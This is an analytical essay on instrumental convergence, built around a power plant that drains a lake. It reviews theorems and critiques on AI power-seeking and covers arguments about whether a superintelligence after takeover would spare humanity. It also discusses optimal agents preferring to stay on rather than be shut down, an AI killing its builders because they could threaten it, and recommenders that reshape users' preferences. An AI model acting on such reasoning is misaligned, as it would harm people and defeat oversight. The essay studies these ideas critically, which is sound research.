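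The same indifferent agent would behave differently if a had started in another state. If a were already 1111, energy would be useless. Burning h and sparing it would then both give 4, a case where Theorem 1 applies but Theorem 2 does not. If a were 0111, the agent would need to burn only one bit of h. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an indifferent agent burns all of h's bits, or all but one, as long as the other regions have enough uses for the energy, meaning they start with at least as many 0s as h has bits.

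With a back at 0000, the next table shows what happens as the agent gives h more weight.

| Weight on h | Utility if h stays as it is | Highest utility | What the best plan does to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | burns all four bits |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 4 | burns all four bits |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | burns all four, or burns two and keeps two 1s |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | 4.5 | burns two bits and keeps two 1s |
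| 1 | 5 | 5 | several plans tie, including one that leaves h alone |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | rewrites h as 1111 |

At a weight of 0.25, the state of h can change utility by at most 1, while its energy is worth 2 elsewhere, so Theorem 3 guarantees interference. At a weight of 0.5, the two amounts are equal and the theorem no longer applies, but every optimal plan still burns at least half of h. Interference can therefore happen even when the theorem's condition is not met.

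At a weight of 2, the agent stops taking energy from h and spends energy on it instead. It burns two bits of a, uses one unit of energy to change the 0 in h into a 1, and uses the other to set a bit in a. None of the three theorems covers this change to h, because changing a bit yields no energy, so it counts as a null action. If the people in h wanted that bit to stay a 0, the additional weight on their region has not helped them.

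Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever the agent's values are, it does not leave h alone. This is slightly too strong. If the agent gives h a weight of exactly 1, leaving h alone ties for the best option. And if h had started as 1111, an agent that gave it a weight of 1 or more would have had no reason to touch it. The region would then survive because it was already in the state the agent likes best, not because the agent values leaving things as they were.

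### What the model assumes

The theorems hold only for agents and worlds that fit the model, which simplifies both in several ways.

- The agent maximises perfectly. It finds the best plan out of all feasible ones, which no real system can do in a complicated environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates this to strip the same regions if it could work out how, but their model doesn't indicate when a given system would.
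- Only the final state counts. The agent loses nothing by delay, so it can spend as long as it likes gathering resources first.
- Nobody resists. People appear only as part of the way a region responds to the agent's actions, and the agent can predict those responses. A modeller would have to build in the costs of a lawsuit or a blockade by hand.
- Regions are separate. Heat, smoke and polluted water do not cross from one to another, so the model leaves out side effects that spill over a boundary.
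- The agent is outside the world it acts on, unlike an embedded agent.

Whether a particular place offers a cheap lunch is a question of fact. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that the Earth offers none, since sunlight alone supplies about ten million joules per square metre of land each day. They also argue that abundant resources elsewhere are no reason to expect an agent to leave people alone, because it could take those resources as well as the Earth's.

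In the model, the agent will trade with the people in a region if that gets it the most from the region, so the model does not imply that the agent must use force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to keep trading only while trade yields more than taking the resources outright, which depends on how powerful the agent is compared with everyone else.

### Do most goals favour power?

The regional model concerns an agent with a known objective. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is an attempt to describe agents whose objectives nobody knows. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent's actions move it between a finite set of states, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward, with later rewards multiplied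 by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.

They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can achieve starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

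Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the agent is in a shutdown state that it can never leave, its power is ½, the average of one such number. If it can stay where it is or move permanently to another state, its power is ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The main results rely on symmetry. Roughly, if the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, then the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" is defined by reassigning any reward function's values among the states in every possible way. At least as many of the resulting functions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

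In a small example, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward ends up switched off, in room 1 or in room 2. If it stays on, it can choose either room. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to these three states, one to each, and staying on is best in four of them. With ten rooms instead of two, staying on would be best in ten cases out of eleven.

These results cover only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend them to the policies that real systems learn. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

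We can also conclude little about the plant from the results. A reward for tonnes produced gives the same value to every state with the same output. Reassigning those values among states would give some high-output states the reward originally assigned to zero output. Most of the reward functions counted are therefore ones that no designer would write.

### Designers do not choose rewards at random

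Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, develops this kind of objection at length against the argument that AI agents will seek so much power that they permanently disempower humanity. In his example, an agent who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most reassignments of moral value among these options would make it best to do something other than help, but that is no reason to expect an agent with even moderately good morals to harm her.

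He also describes a problem for the counting method itself, which appears when "Dreamland" replaces the single shutdown state. Dreamland is a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that going there is best under most reward functions. In the example with two rooms, ten dream states would make Dreamland best in ten cases out of twelve.

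Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two responses. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as much the same. The count would then go back to one in three, but this reply depends on assumptions about how agents evaluate states that the theorems were meant to avoid.

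This is a strong objection to using the theorems as a forecast. They still show that a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown has to choose the reward with some care. Thorstad grants this but denies the theorems show that taking such care will be hard. Evidence that it will be hard has to come from elsewhere, such as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's reasons why rewards predictably leave things out.

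Thorstad objects less to the narrow claim about indifferent agents, which he calls "plausible, but not especially novel". As an example, he says that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He does object when Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their conclusion to agents that care about people. He notes that the designers choose the weight on region h and could make it large. Resources would then flow into h, which is not obviously bad.

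The example with a weight of 2 is a partial reply. More weight protects the people in h only if the agent values the same things they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad is right that their theorems do not support this claim.

He also suggests other remedies, such as moral constraints on the agent's actions, aversion to risk, or an upper limit on utility. An upper limit alone would not protect a region the agent gives no weight. In the four-bit example, the indifferent agent can never get a utility above 4, yet it burns h to reach 4. Constraints on actions are more promising, because they can remove the harmful plan from the agent's options.

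Thorstad also objects that the theorists imagine agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Bostrom's answer is that intelligence and final goals are independent, so an agent might understand why people value the lake without being moved by it. Thorstad replies that the lack of moral motivation also needs an argument. If an agent is defined as maximising tonnes, the lack follows from the definition. It doesn't follow for a trained system, which may learn internal objectives that differ from the reward used in training.

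### Having resources and pursuing them

A resource can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take, even setting aside the risk of failure. He accuses Bostrom of moving too quickly from the claim that resources would be valuable to the claim that agents will probably pursue them.

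In one of his examples, an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its own mind, develop new technology or stockpile resources, because all of these would delay the delivery.

The milk example differs from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model in one respect, which is that the agent does worse the longer it takes. This removes the incentive to stockpile, but it doesn't protect everything outside the goal. If the quickest route runs through a neighbour's flower bed, an agent that is indifferent to flowers will take it.

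Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He finds three tendencies. The agent favours choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options later. He finds no such tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. An agent with more options later may need more resources to create them, but the two can also come apart. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the preservation of goals, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require it.)

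This result counts against the broad claim but has little bearing on the narrow one. An agent with random desires about the whole world will almost certainly have some preference about the lake, and is as likely to want it full as empty. The plant's agent has no such preference. This indifference is very common in the objectives people write, though it would be extremely rare in Gallow's sample.

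Partial concern could also limit how far an agent goes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, partly because they may place at least modest value on the welfare of people in other countries. Under Theorem 3, an agent that places modest value on a region still takes resources from it if they are worth more to the agent elsewhere. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something, and in the four-bit example a weight of 0.75 on h was enough to save two of the 1s.

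### When power is hard to compare

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the broad claim against Thorstad and Gallow. He drops the division into regions and the rewards for individual states. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to an outcome, and it maximises expected utility. Its utility function is random. Swapping utilities between outcomes gives an equally likely pattern, no pattern is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

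Here, a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, a random agent chooses it with probability 1.

Gallow had warned that the thesis becomes trivial if power just means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Free birthday candles, he wrote, are valuable in that sense too. Tarsney agrees that his own proofs are elementary but thinks the results are still informative. An agent that can extend its options in every direction will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to do so. Survival also usually counts as a form of power, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left,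 and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Tarsney considers the case for resources "a bit more tenuous", because it assumes that money or energy helps with any end.

The main limitation is that real choices usually open some options and close others, so there may be no general answer about which choice gives more power. Tarsney gives an example with four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth.

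An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally prefers the first position, which gives it a utility of 1 instead of ⅚. An agent that wants one outcome and dislikes the other three equally prefers the other position, which makes the outcome it wants more likely and gives it a utility of ½ instead of ⅓. Without knowing which type of agent is more common, nobody can predict which position a random agent would choose.

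The uncertainty matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximiser would find that attractive, unless it already had very good prospects or had to give up a great deal to seek power. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting the behaviour of future AI agents if they operate among many others of comparable strength, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they want. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

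Power in his sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense either. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with whatever anyone suggests, every one of them can bring about any outcome. Agents that want different things and won't defer to one another can't all have that ability. Physical resources can cause conflict even if nobody disputes who is in control, as with the plant and the trout.

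## When a strong optimiser would leave something alone

The plant's agent drains the lake because the water is worth more to it than the pumping costs. An agent that maximises its utility will leave a region's resources where they are when

V ≤ C + S

V is how much better the agent could do with the resources than without them. C is what it would lose in the process of taking them, and S is any value it places on sparing the region. All three are measured in the agent's own utility. If V equals C + S, the agent has no reason to prefer either course.

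Suppose the lake's water would add 50 tonnes to the plant's output, and the pumps would use electricity that could otherwise have produced 10 tonnes. An agent with no concern for the lake drains it for a net gain of 40 tonnes. It would leave the water alone if a fine reduced its output by at least another 40 tonnes, or if it valued a full lake as much as 40 tonnes of output. How much the people nearby value the lake makes no difference unless they can change the output gained from the water, the output lost by taking it, or the value the agent places on a full lake. This comparison covers only taking resources, so an agent that leaves the water in place might still warm it.

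### Regions that are useless, costly or defended

The simplest way to meet the condition is for V to be zero, as when air cools the machinery just as well as water. But whether something is useless depends on what the agent can do. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), suggests that people keep cows partly because they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful to them. The horse population fell dramatically after the car was invented.

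A region can also be protected if its resources are hard to extract. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an estimate that living things on an average square metre of land hold about a hundred million joules of chemical energy, roughly what sunlight delivers there in ten days. An indifferent agent will burn the plants and animals for even this small amount if extracting the energy uses less than it yields. This protection therefore weakens as the agent's technology improves.

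People can raise C by resisting, for example with a lawsuit or a blockade. Resistance only works if the agent expects to lose something from it, and it can backfire. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, might build another that could threaten the first. He thinks killing them would probably be easier than monitoring them all forever. In that case, their ability to resist gives the agent an extra reason to remove them.

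Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares's post, thinks this reason would matter most to a fairly weak AI, because a very powerful one could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, people are in most danger from an agent that could win a fight with them but can't safely ignore them.

A short horizon lowers V for anything that takes time to pay off. If the plant closes on Friday and a pipeline to the lake would take three months to build, the agent gains nothing by starting. The short horizon doesn't protect water already at the inlet. Impatience can even increase what the agent loses by sparing a region, as Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* explains. If an AI had to delay its industrial expansion by a month to keep people alive, a patient AI would lose almost nothing, while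 an impatient one might lose much more than a millionth of everything it values. But impatient AIs would also have less reason to seize power and would be more likely to accept a deal.

### When trade pays better than seizure

An agent may also leave a region's owners in place because it gains more by trading with them than by taking what they have. Hall expected in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to gain from trade, and Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only until it would gain more by seizing the owners' resources.

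Hall's argument draws on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

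However, Ricardo's law compares trade only with no trade, not with seizure. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, but if conquering Sylvania and using its land would save a net two hours, conquest is the better choice. Yudkowsky adds that the calculation assumes everyone will still be there to work. Feeding a horse enough to keep it alive isn't always profitable, and Ricardo's law doesn't imply that people could produce more from the sunlight they use than a superintelligence could.

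Trade has a better chance when seizure might fail. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI that gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. But suppose that each extra dollar matters less to it than the one before, according to

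u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. This utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5. If the AI sees a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, the promise is worth 0.51 × u(x). The smallest whole-dollar offer that brings this above 0.5 is $394.

An AI with this utility function will accept some deal whenever it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Once it is nearly certain that it would win, it may refuse every offer. The paper proposes training AIs to have these preferences, but acknowledges that caution learned from small gambles might not carry over to a real chance to take over the world.

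### Goals that an agent can fully satisfy

With that utility function, wealth beyond the first thousand dollars is worth almost nothing. A goal that an agent can achieve completely might seem even safer, because in the four-bit example energy became useless once every bit in region a was a 1.

Now suppose the plant's agent gets a reward of 1 if it produces 1,000 tonnes this year and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is the probability that it has succeeded. Even when the warehouse seems to hold 1,000 tonnes, the scales may be faulty or a fire may have destroyed part of the stock since the last count, so the agent can nearly always raise that probability a little. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there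 are ten than by stopping.

Suppose the chance of failure is one in a million, and the agent could cut it to one in a billion by draining the lake to run a second production line. Its expected reward would rise from 0.999999 to 0.999999999, a gain of 0.000000999. If nothing in the objective counts against draining the lake, and draining it carries no risk, C and S are both zero and the agent drains it. It might then look for a way to cut the chance of failure to one in a trillion.

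These gains are limited, though. When the chance of failure is one in a million, all further precautions together can add at most a millionth to the expected reward. An agent would not drain the lake just to be more certain of success if it valued the lake at more than that, or if it saw a two-in-a-million chance that the authorities would respond by confiscating the stock. An agent rewarded for every extra tonne has no such limit and might accept much larger risks. A bounded goal therefore gives real protection when taking the lake is risky for the agent, but little when the agent can take it without risk.

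An agent that dislikes uncertainty can also have a reason to seize control, as the agent that had to make exactly 15 widgets did. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers the same incentive in an AI that would spend its wages on making paperclips, and concludes that slightly higher pay would outweigh the incentive.

An agent may also have many goals, only some of which can be fully satisfied. Yudkowsky suspects that training might produce a utility function with a hundred pieces, at least one of which the AI could always improve by spending a little more energy. He thinks this is likely because a utility function that covers the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. He doesn't prove this conjecture about what training produces.

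He also makes a simpler argument from what companies want. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. A company that wants an AI to cure cancer needs one that keeps trying when its first approach fails, and if that company settled for less, a competitor would still build one. This is a good reason to expect persistent AIs, but a weaker reason to expect AIs with unlimited goals, since an agent can work very hard on a task and still stop when it's done.

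### Agents that stop at "good enough"

A maximiser with a bounded goal keeps acting because it can always do slightly better by becoming more certain that it has reached the goal. In 1956 Herbert Simon described the satisficer, an agent that carries out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent that gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 9, which meets its target.

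If the plant's agent were a satisficer with a threshold of 0.999, it would have no need to drain the lake when its chance of success was already 0.999999. But a plan that includes draining the lake would also pass the threshold, and nothing in the agent's goal counts against that plan. The lake is probably safe if the agent takes whichever acceptable plan requires the least work, but if it takes the first one it finds, whether it drains the lake depends on the order of the search. A satisficer is still an improvement on a maximiser, which is certain to choose the harmful plan if that plan is best by any margin. Quantilizers, a related design, pick at random from among the better plans.

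A satisficer that can alter itself or build other agents raises a further problem. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* compares two worlds, one with an agent that maximises U and one with an agent that satisfices it:

E[U, given a maximiser] ≥ E[U, given a satisficer]

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. A maximiser therefore expects at least as much utility as a satisficer, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. Without such punishment, a satisficer can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly warn that building a powerful sub-agent would be a sure way to satisfice. Yudkowsky compares this to a lazy person who can create genies and might find it least effort to create genies that aren't lazy.

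The inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan for a satisficer if an ordinary plan is, not that the satisficer will choose it. An agent with an easy target may find an ordinary plan first. The danger is greater when the target is so hard to reach that few ordinary plans would meet it. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that its own proposal avoids this instability, because an AI with the utility function above already maximises expected utility and has no obvious reason to change its preferences. But because the AI is a maximiser, it still values small gains in certainty.

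### Whether abundance would protect the Earth

People have applied most of these arguments to a much larger region than the lake. In 2015 the physicist Frank Tipler claimed that resources are so plentiful that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. This claim has some merit, because computers may be easier to cool in space and solar panels may work better in the asteroid belt. As long as an AI has a limited number of machines, any machine it uses on Earth is one it can't use at a better site, and that loss is part of C.

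The limit wouldn't last if the machines could build more machines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that the AI could then strip the Earth as well as the asteroids. An AI built on Earth would also have a reason to start there. In the *Transcript* of a Bankless podcast question session, Yudkowsky says that an AI could begin colonising the universe slightly earlier if it used up the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface.

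Yudkowsky's essay on the Sun estimates how much sunlight a superintelligence would give up by sparing the Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all the Sun's light, it would have to leave a hole to keep the Earth lit. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose that share of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who he says has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Similarly, an AI with no interest in anything on Earth would do slightly better by closing the hole.

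In the break-even condition, abundance makes V a tiny share of what the AI has, but V stays above zero. If C is less than V and S is zero, the AI takes the sunlight. This works as a reply to Tipler's argument, which is the only one Yudkowsky means it to answer. He notes that an AI that did want people to survive wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts in total, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

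### Whether slight concern would be enough

Because sparing people would take so few resources, the question becomes whether S would be exactly zero. Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He thinks an AI that spared people would lose resources mostly by expanding more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, and he guesses the delay would be about a month. A difference that small would matter less to the AI than even a very weak preference for or against human survival.

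He argues that weak preferences of this sort are common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping strangers and respecting gods they don't believe in. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident that an AI wouldn't care about people at all. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that language models might come to care about people by picking up some of the values in the human writing they learn from. It also stresses that even if keeping humanity alive takes few resources, the AI must still care enough that letting humanity die out isn't an easy choice.

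Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny amount of care would be enough to spare us, but he and Soares doubt that an AI would have the right kind. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but expects it would then build an improved imitation. He compares this with people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. He thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about actual people, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving AI the right goals.

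There is also an ambiguity in "slight concern". Suppose that an AI could eventually use N galaxies, that sparing people would cost it a fraction f of them, and that it values their survival at s. If its utility rises in proportion to the number of galaxies, it spares people only if

s ≥ f × N

Suppose an AI could use N galaxies, where N is a billion, and sparing humanity would mean giving up one billionth of them. If its utility is proportional to N, it has to value human survival as much as an entire galaxy, so a slight preference for sparing us isn't enough. If its utility is instead the logarithm of N, giving up a small fraction f lowers its utility by about f, however large N is, and a value of one billionth is enough. Christiano's examples suggest that people often behave more like the agent with logarithmic utility and set aside a small share of what they have for minor concerns, but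 an AI might not. We therefore can't conclude that an AI would spare humanity just because doing so takes a small share of the universe, without some assumption about the form of its preferences.

During the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Redwood Research argued in more detail that even slight concern for people could lead an AI to spare them. It assumed that AIs with the wrong goals had already taken over. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion into space by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Any delay would permanently lose some resources, because galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands, but Redwood Research estimated the loss at well under a billionth of the reachable resources.

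An AI might have a motive to keep people alive because of its own preferences, or because it could trade with someone else who cares about people, such as an alien civilisation it expects to meet. Redwood Research guesses that there is an 85% chance of at least a small motive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together these give a roughly 70% chance that the AI has a small motive and that it is enough to keep people alive. After adding other causes of death, such as fighting during the takeover, Redwood estimates a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

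These figures are guesses, and Redwood Research itself calls them low-effort and very speculative. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. They differ mostly on how likely it is that an AI would value human survival, or that someone else would compensate it for keeping humans alive, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

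Redwood Research also describes three cases in which a small motive to spare people would fail. The AI might be impatient, or it might never get round to acting on the motive, since people and organisations are generally bad at carrying out tiny, easy priorities that have little to do with their main work. The third case is a race between AIs that can't coordinate, which Christiano thinks is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but an AI that falls a few days behind its rivals might lose a large part of its share. For that AI, sparing people would mean giving up far more than a billionth of its share, and, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem, a weak preference can't outweigh the gain from not sparing them. Soares doubts that such races would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain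 a decisive advantage quickly.

Even a motive that leads an optimiser to spare something may protect very little of it. Redwood Research notes that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boil, and that storing and running digital copies of their minds might take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. An agent with only a slight wish for trout to survive could move a few dozen into a tank and drain the lake.

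## How the rest of the world is reshaped without being used up

The plant's agent can also warm or dam the lake, which changes it without using up its water. In the simplest case, the lake's temperature doesn't affect production but its level does, so the agent has a reason to choose the level.

### By-products

Suppose the warming is proportional to output. An agent that produces 100 tonnes a day warms the lake by 0.5 degrees, and a stronger one that produces 1,000 tonnes warms it by 5 degrees. If the lake reaches 16 degrees in a normal summer and its trout die above 20, the weaker agent hardly disturbs them and the stronger one kills them. The lake reaches 20 degrees at 800 tonnes a day, so an inspector who visited at 100, 300 and 700 tonnes would have found healthy fish each time.

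The water warms more under stronger optimisation because producing more output takes more of the activity that heats it, and the reward gives the agent no reason to stop at 800 tonnes.

A strong optimiser may also remove protections that a weaker one leaves alone. Suppose the engineers built a pond to cool the water before it returns to the lake, and the pond's pumps use electricity that could produce one more tonne a day. A weak agent might never examine the pond, but an agent trying to produce every tonne it can will switch the pumps off.

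But stronger optimisation doesn't always increase a by-product. Heat that escapes into the lake comes from fuel the plant has paid for, so a better optimiser may find a use for it. If it cuts the heat lost per tonne by 90%, it can produce ten times as much and still warm the lake by only 0.5 degrees. It would have no such reason to cut a pollutant that costs nothing to release. The extra damage is also small when there is little left to gain. Going from 990 to 1,000 tonnes, for example, adds only 0.05 degrees. The warming may also have a limit, because warm water cools machinery poorly. Beyond some temperature, further warming would reduce output, so the agent would prevent it. But that temperature depends on the machinery, and it might be 30 degrees.

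### Changes that raise the score

Now suppose the lake falls below the plant's intake pipe for 30 days each summer, which stops production. The plant makes 1,000 tonnes a day, so a dam that keeps the water above the pipe adds 30,000 tonnes a year. The lake holds more water than before, but wading birds lose the mud they fed on when the water fell each summer.

Like the agent that had to make exactly 15 widgets, an agent can gain by making its surroundings more regular. The plant might face unpredictable floods, strikes at the ore mine and visitors whose boats foul the intake. The agent could put the stream in a concrete channel, tie the mine to a long exclusive contract and fence off the shore. The stream still flows and the visitors are unharmed, but they no longer do anything unexpected near the plant.

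Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to tell such changes from by-products. They draw the situation as a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. For the plant, part of it would look like this:

production → waste heat → lake temperature

dam → summer water level → output → reward

An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if influencing X, separately from everything else its decision affects, would make a difference to its expected utility. In symbols, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

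E[U, if X were as decision d would make it] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through X to its utility. The summer water level lies on such a path. The agent's decision also affects the lake's temperature, but the temperature doesn't affect its utility unless warm water starts to hamper the machinery.

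The diagram only shows where an incentive is possible, not whether it exists in a given case or how strong it is. A variable can also change a great deal without any incentive. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might affect a variable in the same way even though the variable contributes nothing to utility. (*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a further distinction between these incentives and intentions, which concern the reasons an agent chose its policy.)

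Removing an incentive therefore addresses only one of the two ways in which the world changes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause harm there, and stable if side effects are unlikely to be bad. A puzzle box is both, because it opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Removing the incentive is enough to protect something like the puzzle box, but it doesn't protect the trout, because the agent never had a reason to warm the lake.

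### Making people easier to predict

An optimiser can also increase its reward by changing people's preferences. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender system whose reward depends on clicks and has no term for users' opinions. The posts it shows influence a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, the system can raise its click rate with posts that stir strong emotions.

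Researchers first tested this idea on simulated people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can learn to predict better, or it can make its audience more predictable by changing what people like or driving away those whose clicks are hard to guess. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

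Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning algorithm would discover this second source of accuracy. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating reduced its reward by ½ in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. The learning algorithm counted only the current reward, so the agent should have learned never to cooperate. With ordinary versions of the algorithm, it almost never cooperated.

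The result changed when Krueger and colleagues trained many agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate collected the benefits a round later, so they scored well and were copied. Many populations learned to cooperate, although the scoring rule was the same and each agent still counted only its current reward.

In a toy news recommender, showing a simulated user an article always increased that user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 runs, the versions with copying became accurate faster, but they also changed users' interests more, and changed both interests and the mix of users sooner. The audience typically ended up with only one type of user.

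At the same level of accuracy, copying produced more shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This is modest evidence that only the stronger learners could exploit the audience's malleability. But Krueger and colleagues built that malleability into the environment, so the experiment doesn't measure how malleable real readers are. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

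Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how users' preferences changed. Their simulated users began with similar tastes. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were in either of two regions of the space of possible tastes, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time.

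Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives the average totals. The last row is for a recommender whose objective included all three scores.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
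|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Of the three recommenders, the long-term one got the most engagement, so it would have looked best to someone who measured only that. But it had moved its users' tastes to one region, where they were easier to satisfy, and the engagement came from items they would originally have valued at about zero.

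The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. This change was a by-product, since the recommender didn't count future engagement and so gained nothing from changing users. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, these simulated preferences were manipulable but not stable. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that it may not do so in real settings.

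### Chatbots trained on approval

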